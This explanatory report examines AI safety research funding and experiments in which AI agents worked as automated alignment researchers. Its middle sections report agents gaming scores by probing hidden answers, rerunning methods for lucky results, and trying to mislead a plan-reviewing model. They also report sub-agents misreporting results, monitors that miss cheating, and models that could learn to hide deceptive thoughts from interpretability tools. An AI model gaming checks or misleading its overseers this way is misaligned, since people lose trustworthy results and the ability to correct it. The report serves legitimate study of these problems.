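Resolution's founders complain that safety research at AI companies has become too narrow. Farquhar and Shah partly agree. They have the impression that few technical safety researchers, especially at AI companies, work on AI far more capable than today's.

DeepMind's team has shifted its work closer to current products. It used to avoid problems that were urgent for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed unlike the dangers of future systems. It now thinks today's models probably resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. Farquhar and Shah also admit that they probably started some useful work on current systems late because of their interest in the future.

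This is a reasonable defence of working on current models, but if every company relies on it and the resemblance turns out to be weak, they will all have made the same mistake. When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it similarly said that the field needs research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems. It added that AI companies have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research.

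### Sharing the results

A safety method that only one company uses doesn't make other companies' models safer. When OpenAI started the Superalignment team, it promised to share the results widely and called helping with other companies' models an important part of the team's work. DeepMind says it has not published most of its work on safeguards, or its recent experiments on debate. Some secrecy is sensible because a published description of a safeguard can help people get round it, but secrecy also prevents other companies from using the work.

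The companies do publish a good deal. Anthropic has released the software for its automated alignment researchers so that other developers can use it on their own models. DeepMind has released tools for examining the internal workings of its open Gemma 3 models, and OpenAI and Anthropic published findings from a joint trial of alignment evaluations. A rival still needs computing power to use a published method and may have to delay a product, so publication works best for methods that require little computing and cause little delay.

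Frontier AI companies also fund outside research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its fund of more than £27 million. The fund typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, in subjects including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects receive money. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from the company and several partners for outside research on safety when many AI systems interact.

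These grants are small compared with Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution. They widen the range of ideas, where company research seems weakest. But a theorist who receives one still has to persuade a company to try her method on a model that only its staff can use.

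## What AI systems have achieved as safety researchers

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, Princeton and Meta gave AI agents real research problems and published the results. The agents did very well when they had a score to improve, but poorly when they had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that imitates people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A small "teacher" model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger "student" model learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to end up much better than its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

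(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, the score is 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own methods, shared code and findings, and reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day and earned $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August experiment, their time would have cost about $16,800. The agents therefore scored much higher for a similar sum, although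 the comparison isn't quite fair because the people only tuned existing methods.

Some of the agents' methods are simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. Giving each agent a different rough starting direction also helped. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

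The methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that the best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4. They report that this method had scored 0.78 earlier, well below the best method's 0.97, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective one. On Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which could be chance, and they suspect that they used too crude a way of reading the model's preferences. Nobody has shown whether the 0.97 method works on a commercial model.

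The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

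Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even agents that didn't cheat could pick whichever version happened to score best on the test. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 on new tasks are so a better guide to the method's value than the 0.97. Anthropic also says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

### Ten failures with existing tests

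Chen and colleagues reported their August experiment in a blog post and a paper. In the blog post's title, they say that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures". The paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), omits "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people have already defined and built tests for.

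The limit matters because the agents improve a method by scoring it repeatedly, so they can't work on a failure that has no test, even if it is the most dangerous one. A failure may lack a test because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. The blog post's summary mentions the limit, but someone who reads only the title could conclude that agents can fix alignment failures in general.

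The blog version says that an objective test decides whether a fix works, rather than a fallible human. The paper version says more cautiously that tests specified in advance decide. But humans chose those tests, after looking through about 25 questions and 25 answers from each.

The table lists the ten failures, and how the final test for each differed from the ones the agents were trying to improve on.

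| Failure | What the model does wrong | What was new in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | False assumptions, with repeated pressure |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | New text-adventure games |
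| Deception | Says something it knows to be false | New reasons to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets someone's race or gender affect what it writes | New occupations and a new kind of story |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European data-protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure instead of doing what the user wants | Games that reward unethical choices |
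| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

For each failure, the agents tried to improve their scores on three to five tests at once. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The evaluator combined the scores by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that closes 60%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three tests gets about 26% overall. If it closes 60%, 30% and 0%, it gets zero, so an agent can't do well by neglecting one of the tests.

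The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the final test, which the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always helped in automated audits too, where one model invents new situations to provoke the failure and then grades the response. But when agents worked on a single test, the improvement did not carry over.

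The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for instance, the full group of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

### The contest with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea, and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but not to come up with it. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the experimenters built and tested each one.

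The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On three of them, every human idea either failed to score above zero or harmed the model's other abilities.

The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each. Running five of them for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the graphics processors, while a single human idea could cost $1,200.

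However, the people had to submit an idea without seeing any results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of so many scores also favours methods that scored well partly by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would look about 8 points better than it really was. The authors therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

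They also checked whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. Thirty runs that began with one of the researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Different starting points had helped a lot in the April experiment, but those were rough directions rather than finished proposals, and the agents in August began by reading a survey of the published research.

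For the same reason, the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless, and the agents relied heavily on them. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach, in which the model learns from its own answers to questions that put no pressure on it. When the experimenters told the agents to reject any method that another model rated as unoriginal, the methods became more original and scored at least as well on the tests. In the audits, the more original method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

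### Side effects, cheating and a larger model

All ten methods made the model worse at following instructions, and for five of the failures the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The blog post plays this down by saying that the methods preserved the models' general abilities, while the paper says that they "largely" did. The methods passed the experiment's safeguard because, with only 200 prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A business would probably notice such a change in a product it used every day.

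A monitoring model searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it made training data that copied the format of the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Some agents did more than one of these. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The authors warn that these agents were not trying very hard to hide their cheating, and that other agents might try harder.

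In the trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, mentioned earlier, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model. It could only create training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

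That is an impressive result for so little data, and it comes closer than anything else in the experiment to the work AI developers need. But the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that the agent was trying to score higher on, and it covers only these failures. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvement survives further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

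### Two questions without a score

Chen and colleagues' agents did not have to decide what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) left more of that decision to the agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's main question to an agent, which could not look up the answer, and asked one of the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote.

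One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, which Resolution also plans to study. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and separate credits for graphics processors.

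The agents did nearly all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

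But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to those the reviewers had started with, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other tried a few detectors that did not work, then made what the reviewer called "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such detector could exist.

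The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviewer built into the experiment never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, though both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

The experimenters found no significant cheating by the agents, which dropped their most exciting claims when the evidence went against them. Assistants working for the main agents misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case. The agent studying personas found that training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly, a result its reviewer thought potentially interesting.

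Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. Its experiments were again too weak, and it contributed nothing new.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The experimenters point out that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. The experiment therefore shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with a person given the same time.

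Even so, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' experiment is informative because the agents in both ran on the same model. This is not a controlled comparison, because the set-ups differ in other ways, such as the number of agents. But the most obvious difference is that one group got a numerical score after each half-hour of training, while the other got written criticism that it could not use.

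### Can agents build the tests?

If agents can work on anything that has a good test, it matters a lot whether they can also make the tests. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper dated 30 October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build difficult tests for research agents. The agent had ten rounds to improve each test. After every round, other models attempted the test and a panel of AI judges checked it for mistakes, since a test can be hard just because it is broken.

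The experimenters varied how much help the agent had. The table gives the models' scores on the final version of one test, in which they judge whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. A lower score means a harder test. The top row comes from a different test because the agent chose its own subject when it had no help.

| Human help | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
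|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84 | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 44 | 51 | 39 | 66 |

The agent got no feedback from Nemotron or Claude Opus 5 while it was building the test, so the test is not just a trap for particular models. Advice during the work also made a difference. While building a test about finding bugs that quietly make a model's training worse, the agent had stopped making progress by the fifth round. The experimenters copied the project and gave one copy three pieces of advice, such as using complete files instead of short extracts. Muse Spark scored 64 on the test built with advice and 88 on the one built without it.

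Li and colleagues ran the agent without help only once, and the detailed instructions always came with selected sources, so it is unclear whether the instructions or the sources mattered more. The judges ran on the same model as the agent and may share its blind spots. The tests measure research ability, not safety. But deciding what is worth testing is just as important in safety research, and Li and colleagues say they do not yet know how to delegate it. They expect agents to need less help as models improve.

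### Finding one bad command in a long record

The same paper presents HackBench, which tests whether a monitoring model can identify the cheating commands in research agents' records. The records come from 13 machine-learning tasks, including the teacher-and-student problem that Wen and colleagues used. A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is cheating.

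The dataset contains 169 records. In 41, the agent cheated on its own. In the other 128, a model inserted the cheating into an honest record and adjusted what followed to match, so the experimenters knew exactly where it was. Monitors are scored from 0 to 100 on F1, which combines the share of cheating commands a monitor finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 65. It found 73% of the cheating commands in an average record, and about 70% of its flags were correct. The weakest of the eight models, GLM-5.2, scored 32.

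Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52 and found 55% of the offending commands. Chen and colleagues used this model to confirm suspected cheating in their experiment, so the true rate of cheating there may well be higher than 2.4%. The comparison is rough because their monitor had the easier task of deciding whether an agent had cheated, rather than naming the command, and had software to help it read long records.

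Every record in HackBench contains cheating, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. A research group with thousands of records would need to know that rate. HackBench also doesn't address Bowkis and colleagues' concern about mistakes that nobody notices, because an honest mistake leaves no command that a monitor could identify as cheating.

### What agents can and cannot do so far

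On this evidence, agents can already reduce a known failure when people have built several good tests for it and each attempt is quick and cheap. They can also improve a method whose performance is measured by a single reliable score, provided that someone tests the result on new data, and do most of the engineering in a project that a person directs. Much of safety researchers' daily work consists of such tasks.

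AI systems cannot yet reliably choose a good test, notice that a line of research is hopeless, or decide what a weak result means. OpenAI's researchers similarly credit people with the main ideas in their safety work. Models are more reliable at monitoring, where they catch a lot of cheating but still miss too much to work without human checks.

This boundary could move quickly. By the time Kirgis and colleagues published, Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model, but they could not use the strongest one because Anthropic had limited its ability to do AI research. Experimenters can also make vague problems measurable. Before HackBench, for example, it would have been hard to measure how much better one model was than another at finding cheating in these records.

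### Would customers buy the measurable work?

An agent needs a clear, quick and cheap way to tell whether a method works, and a customer choosing between two products wants much the same thing. The safety research that is easiest to automate is therefore probably also easier to sell, and donors will probably have to pay for much of the rest. This is an inference, as none of these experiments studied customers. The last column of the table is a guess.

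| Kind of work | Result with agents | Likely customers |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure | Beat one-off human ideas on all seven failures compared | Many for leaks, jailbreaks and prompt injection; few for power seeking |
| Training a strong model with a weak teacher | 0.97, against 0.23 for people | AI developers, if anyone |
| Engineering for a human-led project | Nearly all of it done | Research groups and AI developers |
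| Monitoring other agents | Best model scored 65 out of 100 | Businesses that use agents |
| Designing new tests | Needed detailed human help | AI developers, perhaps governments |
| Answering open-ended questions | Reviewers rejected both papers | None obvious |

The match between what can be measured and what customers will pay for is far from perfect. The teacher-and-student problem has one of the clearest scores in the field, but an ordinary business has no use for the answer. There are also tests for power seeking, but few customers would pay to prevent something they have never seen happen. Customers also buy some things they can't measure, such as legal advice, so a company might sell expert judgement about AI risks based on its reputation.

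Because the work is measurable, it may also become too cheap to support a company. If five agents can search for a fix for less than $1,000 plus the cost of processors, a customer with some technical staff could run the search themselves, and so could the AI developer. A company would then have to charge for something else, such as software that keeps working as models change. A charity doing this kind of research would need less money from investors than Hobbhahn's estimates of $10 million to $100 million suggest, at least while the experiments use small models.

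Donors might get the most for their money by funding tests for failures that don't have any. Once a test exists, companies, charities and developers can all set agents to work on it. Donors may not have to pay for all of the tests, since Meta built and published HackBench, and researchers employed by the British government posed the question about personas.

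## Why investors may under-fund safety research

Any company can now use HackBench to choose a monitor. Some may avoid an expensive accident as a result, but Meta will receive nothing from them. A donor considering a similar project could ask only how much good it would do, while an investor would also have to ask how much of that good somebody would pay for and whether the money would go to the company that did the work.

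Economists have studied whether companies spend too little on research since the 1950s, and most think they do, especially on basic research. Safety research has additional difficulties. Even so, investors have put large sums into a few safety companies.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, looks back on his 1959 paper, one of the first explanations of why companies may under-fund basic research. A company pays for research only if it expects to earn back more than it spends. It can often expect this from applied research, where it knows what product it wants, but basic research may turn out to be useful in an industry where the company sells nothing. The 1959 paper used the example of Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera and found that a fresh dose no longer killed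 them. A company funding his research could not have predicted this discovery or charged everyone who later benefited.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why knowledge is hard to sell. It is expensive to produce and very cheap to copy, so the first buyer can pass it on to everybody else. Patents help only a little, because no patent office could keep track of everyone who benefits from a discovery. If a laboratory discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, everyone who uses the metal for that reason ought to pay the laboratory something, as should a chemist who tests similar metals because of the discovery and anyone who benefits from what the chemist finds. Similarly, researchers discovered that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave more broadly, and any developer can use that finding to check its training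 data without paying them.

Arrow also described a paradox that makes knowledge hard to sell even to an honest buyer. The buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until she has it, and then she no longer needs to pay. A start-up with a new way to train honest models would face this problem when selling to an AI developer. If the start-up explains the method, the developer's researchers can try it themselves, but if it refuses, they have little reason to believe the method works.

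Research is risky too, and nobody can fully insure against its failure. A researcher whose insurance pays out when her project fails has less reason to make it succeed. Large companies can spread the risk over many projects, and shareholders can spread it over many companies, but Arrow expected some under-investment to remain, most of all in basic research, whose results are mostly useful for further research.

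### How much of the value companies keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

Other economists have instead estimated how much society gains when a company spends a little more on research. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used data on American companies and found that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and found a larger gap, with returns of 58% for society and 14% for the company.

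One company's research can either help or hurt another, which makes such studies difficult. A chip maker's discovery may help a maker of medical scanners but take customers from a rival chip maker. To separate these effects, Lucking and colleagues measured how similar each pair of companies was in the technologies they patented and the industries they sold products in. They then looked at what happened to each company when similar ones did more research, using changes in research tax credits to help distinguish cause from coincidence. Companies gained a lot from research by others with similar technology and lost a smaller amount from research by competitors.

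If companies keep 14 points of a 58-point return, they keep roughly a quarter of the value of their extra research. That is far more than 2.2%, but Nordhaus estimated how much of the total value innovators kept as extra profit, while the later studies compare returns on additional spending. None of these studies covers AI safety in particular. Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller companies benefits others less, because they tend to work in technical niches. A small company with a specialised safety tool might therefore keep a larger share of the value it creates than the average company does.

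Companies still do research when they capture little of its benefit, because a small share of a very large benefit can be a good profit. The forum post *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* puts private spending on research at $463 billion a year, compared with $138 billion of public spending. Companies pass over projects when their share of the benefit would not cover the cost, even if the total benefit would be many times the cost.

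### What an investor would pay

A simple rule shows which projects these are. An investor pays for a project if

p × a × V / (1 + r)^T > C.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value to society if the project succeeds, and *a* is the captured share, the part of that value the company can collect as revenue. *T* is the number of years until the revenue arrives, *r* is the yearly return the investor requires, and *C* is the cost. For simplicity, the rule leaves out the expense of selling the product.

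Suppose a team needs $20 million to develop a method that stops AI agents from sabotaging their users' research. The team has a 20% chance of success, the method would be worth $1 billion to society, and any revenue would arrive after five years. If investors want a 30% annual return, their $20 million would have to grow to about $74 million in that time. Since only one such project in five succeeds, the successful one has to bring in about $371 million.

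If the company can capture 5% of the value, it will receive only $50 million. With the 20% chance, its expected revenue is $10 million in five years, which is worth about $2.7 million to the investors today, so they refuse to invest. The company would have to capture about 37% of the value for them to agree.

Society has no reason to require a 30% annual return. At a 3% discount rate, the project is worth about $173 million today, more than eight times its cost. So the world loses a very good project, even though the investors are right to refuse it.

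The result depends a lot on the numbers, which are invented. A required return of 30% may be too high, since investors often ask for that much partly because many start-ups fail, and *p* already includes the risk of failure. At 15%, the company would need to capture only about 20% of the value. A company that captured a quarter of the value, as in the figures from Lucking and colleagues, would therefore be funded at 15% but not at 30%.

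The table shows the smallest share of the value that the company must capture to satisfy its investors, assuming the same cost, value and chance of success as before.

| Years until the money arrives | Investors want 3% a year | Investors want 10% | Investors want 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| 5 | 12% | 16% | 37% |
| 8 | 13% | 21% | 82% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% | 138% |

The last figure is impossible, so investors who want a 30% return would refuse the ten-year project even if the company could collect all of its value. Delay matters much less to someone who wants 3%.

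The rule also makes the investor's job look easier than it is, because it needs a value for *p*, which perhaps nobody knows. In his 2006 essay, Nelson criticised his own early work for assuming that people could put sensible probabilities on the results of research, when often they don't even imagine what will happen. For example, a team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. The surprise led William Shockley to new theoretical work and a Nobel Prize. For a proposal in alignment theory, an investor's figure for *p* would be little more than a guess, since even Resolution's founders can't say which approach will work.

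### Who pays for a disaster that doesn't happen?

The captured share in the example was an assumption. There are several reasons to think it would be low for research on the most serious risks from AI.

If a safety method prevents a disaster, its maker can't charge the people it saved. Most of them wouldn't know they had been in danger, and even those who did might prefer to let somebody else pay, since the method would protect them anyway.

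An AI developer has more reason to pay, because its own model might cause the disaster. But its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $500 billion, or 5% of the damage. Even if the courts work perfectly, the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to pay only 5% of what prevention would be worth to everyone, and the supplier of the safety method would receive part of that.

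Very large investors might gain from safety without selling it, since a disaster would damage everything they own. But a fund that owned 1% of the world's wealth would gain only about $10 million if the project in the example succeeded, which is not nearly enough to justify paying for the whole project. A group of such funds might have reason to share the cost.

### Few customers, and they can copy

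Perhaps eight companies train models powerful enough to need a method against sabotage. To bring in $371 million, the start-up would have to charge each of them about $46 million. A developer starting from nothing might pay this, because with a one-in-five chance of success it would expect to spend $100 million on attempts before one worked. But once the start-up has shown that the method works, a developer won't pay more than $5 million for it if its engineers can copy it for that amount. Eight customers would then bring in at most $40 million, or 4% of the method's value.

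A company that sells to ordinary businesses is in a better position. Ten thousand customers would each have to pay only about $37,000, which is too little to justify building their own version. But they could still get a similar product from a large supplier. Luthien, for example, lost much of its purpose when the makers of coding agents added similar controls to their own products.

The start-up could try to keep its method secret, but Arrow pointed out that using information in a product tends to reveal it, and that people take what they know with them when they change jobs. Secrecy can also make the research less useful. Suppose the method is worth $1 billion to society if all the developers use it, but the company can collect only 5% of that, or $50 million. If the company instead sells the method exclusively to one developer, the method is worth only $200 million to society, but the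 company might collect 40% of that, or $80 million. Its investors would prefer the second plan, which leaves the other developers unprotected.

The rule for investors treats the captured share and the social value as independent, but a company often increases its share by reducing the social value. Patents have a similar disadvantage, because the owner of a patented finding can decide who works on it. Nelson therefore thinks it is usually a mistake to patent scientific findings that other researchers need. Progress in alignment, as much as in other fields, depends on many people trying different ideas.

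Arrow also found a bias against the most important inventions. Suppose factories make a product for $10, and an inventor finds a way to make it for $8. She can charge the factories $2 per unit, the price stays at $10, and she collects the whole benefit. If she finds a way to make it for $1, she may earn most by letting the price fall to $6 so that people buy more. Her customers then get part of the benefit, and she can't charge them for it. Similarly, the maker of a slightly cheaper safety monitor might collect most of what it saves, while the inventor of a method that made AI agents safe enough for hospitals and power stations might leave much of the benefit to other people.

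Large AI developers can avoid some of these problems by doing the research themselves and using it in their own products, and they have enough projects to survive a few failures. But Arrow argued that a company without competitors has less reason to invent than an outsider who can sell the invention to a competitive industry. If an invention would raise the company's yearly profit from $100 million to $130 million, the company gains only $30 million, because it was already earning the rest. If the improvement is big enough, the outsider could collect the full $130 million. Arrow added that a monopoly may find it easier to keep the benefits of its inventions, which could partly offset its weaker incentive.

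### When customers cannot judge the product

Glaeser and Shleifer used a model to show why a seller might do careless work if a contract can't rule it out. Customers' doubts also harm a seller whose work is good. Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't value a particular piece of information may judge it by the average value of similar pieces.

Suppose half the monitors on the market would catch a scheming AI and are worth $1 million each to a customer, while the other half are worthless. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $500,000 for either kind. The makers of the good monitors lose half their revenue, and they probably spent more on research than the makers of the bad ones. An investor who only wants a profit might therefore earn more by backing a company that is good at selling a worthless monitor than one that develops a good monitor.

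Investors therefore have a reason to prefer products that protect against frequent failures, because customers soon learn which of these products work. This is true even of investors who care about safety and believe that rare failures matter more.

### Cancer drugs and short projects

Investors also seem to prefer research that finishes quickly. The best evidence comes from medicine. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, studied cancer drugs, where the length of a trial depends a good deal on how ill the patients are. A company can soon learn whether a drug extends the lives of people who have only months to live, but a trial of a drug meant to prevent cancer in healthy people may take many years.

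A study of cancer research found that private companies invest too little in longer projects, and that the number of years of human life lost as a result appears to be large. Williams said in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* that companies put more money into drugs that take a short time to complete.

In the model, companies may avoid long trials because they are too impatient or because patent rules make long projects less profitable. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the application, so a company whose trial takes five of those years can sell the drug without competition for 15, while one whose trial takes 15 has only five left. Patents matter much less to a company that sells monitoring software, so the cancer evidence applies to AI safety mainly to the extent that impatience is the cause.

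Investors may be somewhat impatient because venture funds typically last about ten years and have to sell their shares before they close. A project that might pay off in 12 years is of little use to a fund already three years old. Another company could buy the start-up earlier, but it will pay less if the start-up has published all its findings.

If superintelligence arrives soon, safety research could do most of its good before the company doing it has earned anything. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, in which case the most useful research would have to succeed very soon. A method can protect people as soon as a few developers use it, but a company may need years to find customers and become profitable. Even research that succeeds quickly may therefore not suit impatient investors.

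### What Goodfire's investors bought

Some investors fund safety research despite these obstacles. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that Goodfire raised its $150 million in February 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, B Capital led the round, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

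To give its investors a 30% annual return, the company would have to be worth about $4.6 billion after five years, even if it issued no more shares. The investors evidently believe that somebody will pay a lot to understand what happens inside AI models.

The announcement suggests who that might be. Goodfire has built software that lets customers examine a model's internal computations, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. The company used its methods to halve a language model's hallucinations, a problem many businesses would pay to reduce. It also works with medical organisations such as the Mayo Clinic. It identified a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente.

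Goodfire says it will use some of the money to continue funding basic research on interpretability. The theory predicts that investors will neglect this kind of work, but Nelson's 1959 paper made an exception for companies with many different products, which have a better chance of using an unexpected discovery. Goodfire's methods could help an AI developer, a hospital or a drug company, so Goodfire would have more uses for a surprising result than an organisation that studied only whether models scheme.

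Goodfire's announcement doesn't say how the company will divide the money, so outsiders can't tell how much will go toward the risks that worry safety researchers most. Some of those researchers think one of the company's main projects could make those risks worse. In an essay published with the announcement, Goodfire compared training a model today to steering a bus using a fogged-up rear-view mirror. The company wants to use interpretability to see what a model is learning and change it during training, which would give developers more control.

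The LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* explains the usual objection to using interpretability tools in training. If a developer uses a tool that detects deceptive thoughts to train a model to have fewer of them, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the tool can't detect. The model would then look honest, and the tool would no longer work. Goodfire's method is somewhat different because it breaks each training update into meaningful parts and chooses which ones to apply. The post leaves open whether this avoids the problem. If it does, investors have paid for an important advance in safety, but if it doesn't, they have paid to reduce hallucinations in a way that could make deception harder to find.

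Companies that protect AI products from attack have attracted buyers too. In 2025, two large computer security companies announced acquisitions, with Palo Alto Networks buying Protect AI and Check Point buying Lakera. Lakera's main product defends chatbots against prompt injection, data leaks and harmful content. Customers already have these problems and can see for themselves whether the product helps.

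So investors have funded interpretability with commercial uses and protection against everyday failures. These examples don't refute the theory, since it allows for investment in projects whose makers can charge for most of what they do. They also give little evidence of how many good projects investors have refused, because a team like the one in the invented example would not appear in the funding news.

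### How much safety work is hidden in other budgets?

An older post by the research organisation Apart, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. One reader objected that the larger figure must include a lot of work on reliability, security, monitoring and interpretability. He said that most of the work he saw in his own job, which had nothing to do with alignment, was of this kind. Apart replied that he was completely right, and that reliability and security get a healthy level of attention in commercial AI.

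The amounts are out of date, but the objection still matters. If businesses pay for a more reliable agent, some of the money supports research that also makes it safer, even if nobody calls it safety research. Counting only organisations with "safety" in their descriptions leaves out this spending and makes the under-funding look worse than it is.

In the example, the start-up was about $321 million short of what its investors needed from a success. It could make up the difference by selling other products that its method makes possible, such as agents that can work overnight without supervision. The investors wouldn't mind where the money came from, but about 87% of the company's revenue would then depend on these other products, and its managers would naturally spend most of their time on them.

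Investors may even put too much money into the safety products that sell best. Lucking and colleagues warn that companies can overspend on research when it mainly takes customers from competitors. If ten start-ups build nearly identical filters against prompt injection, their investors may all hope to win the same customers, but two or three of the start-ups would benefit the world almost as much as all ten. Safety research as a whole could still be underfunded, because few of those start-ups would work on alignment theory or tests for power seeking.

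### Laws and insurance

A law could create customers by requiring developers to use certain safeguards. If the eight developers in the example had to use a proven method against sabotage and couldn't easily make their own, the start-up could charge them much more.

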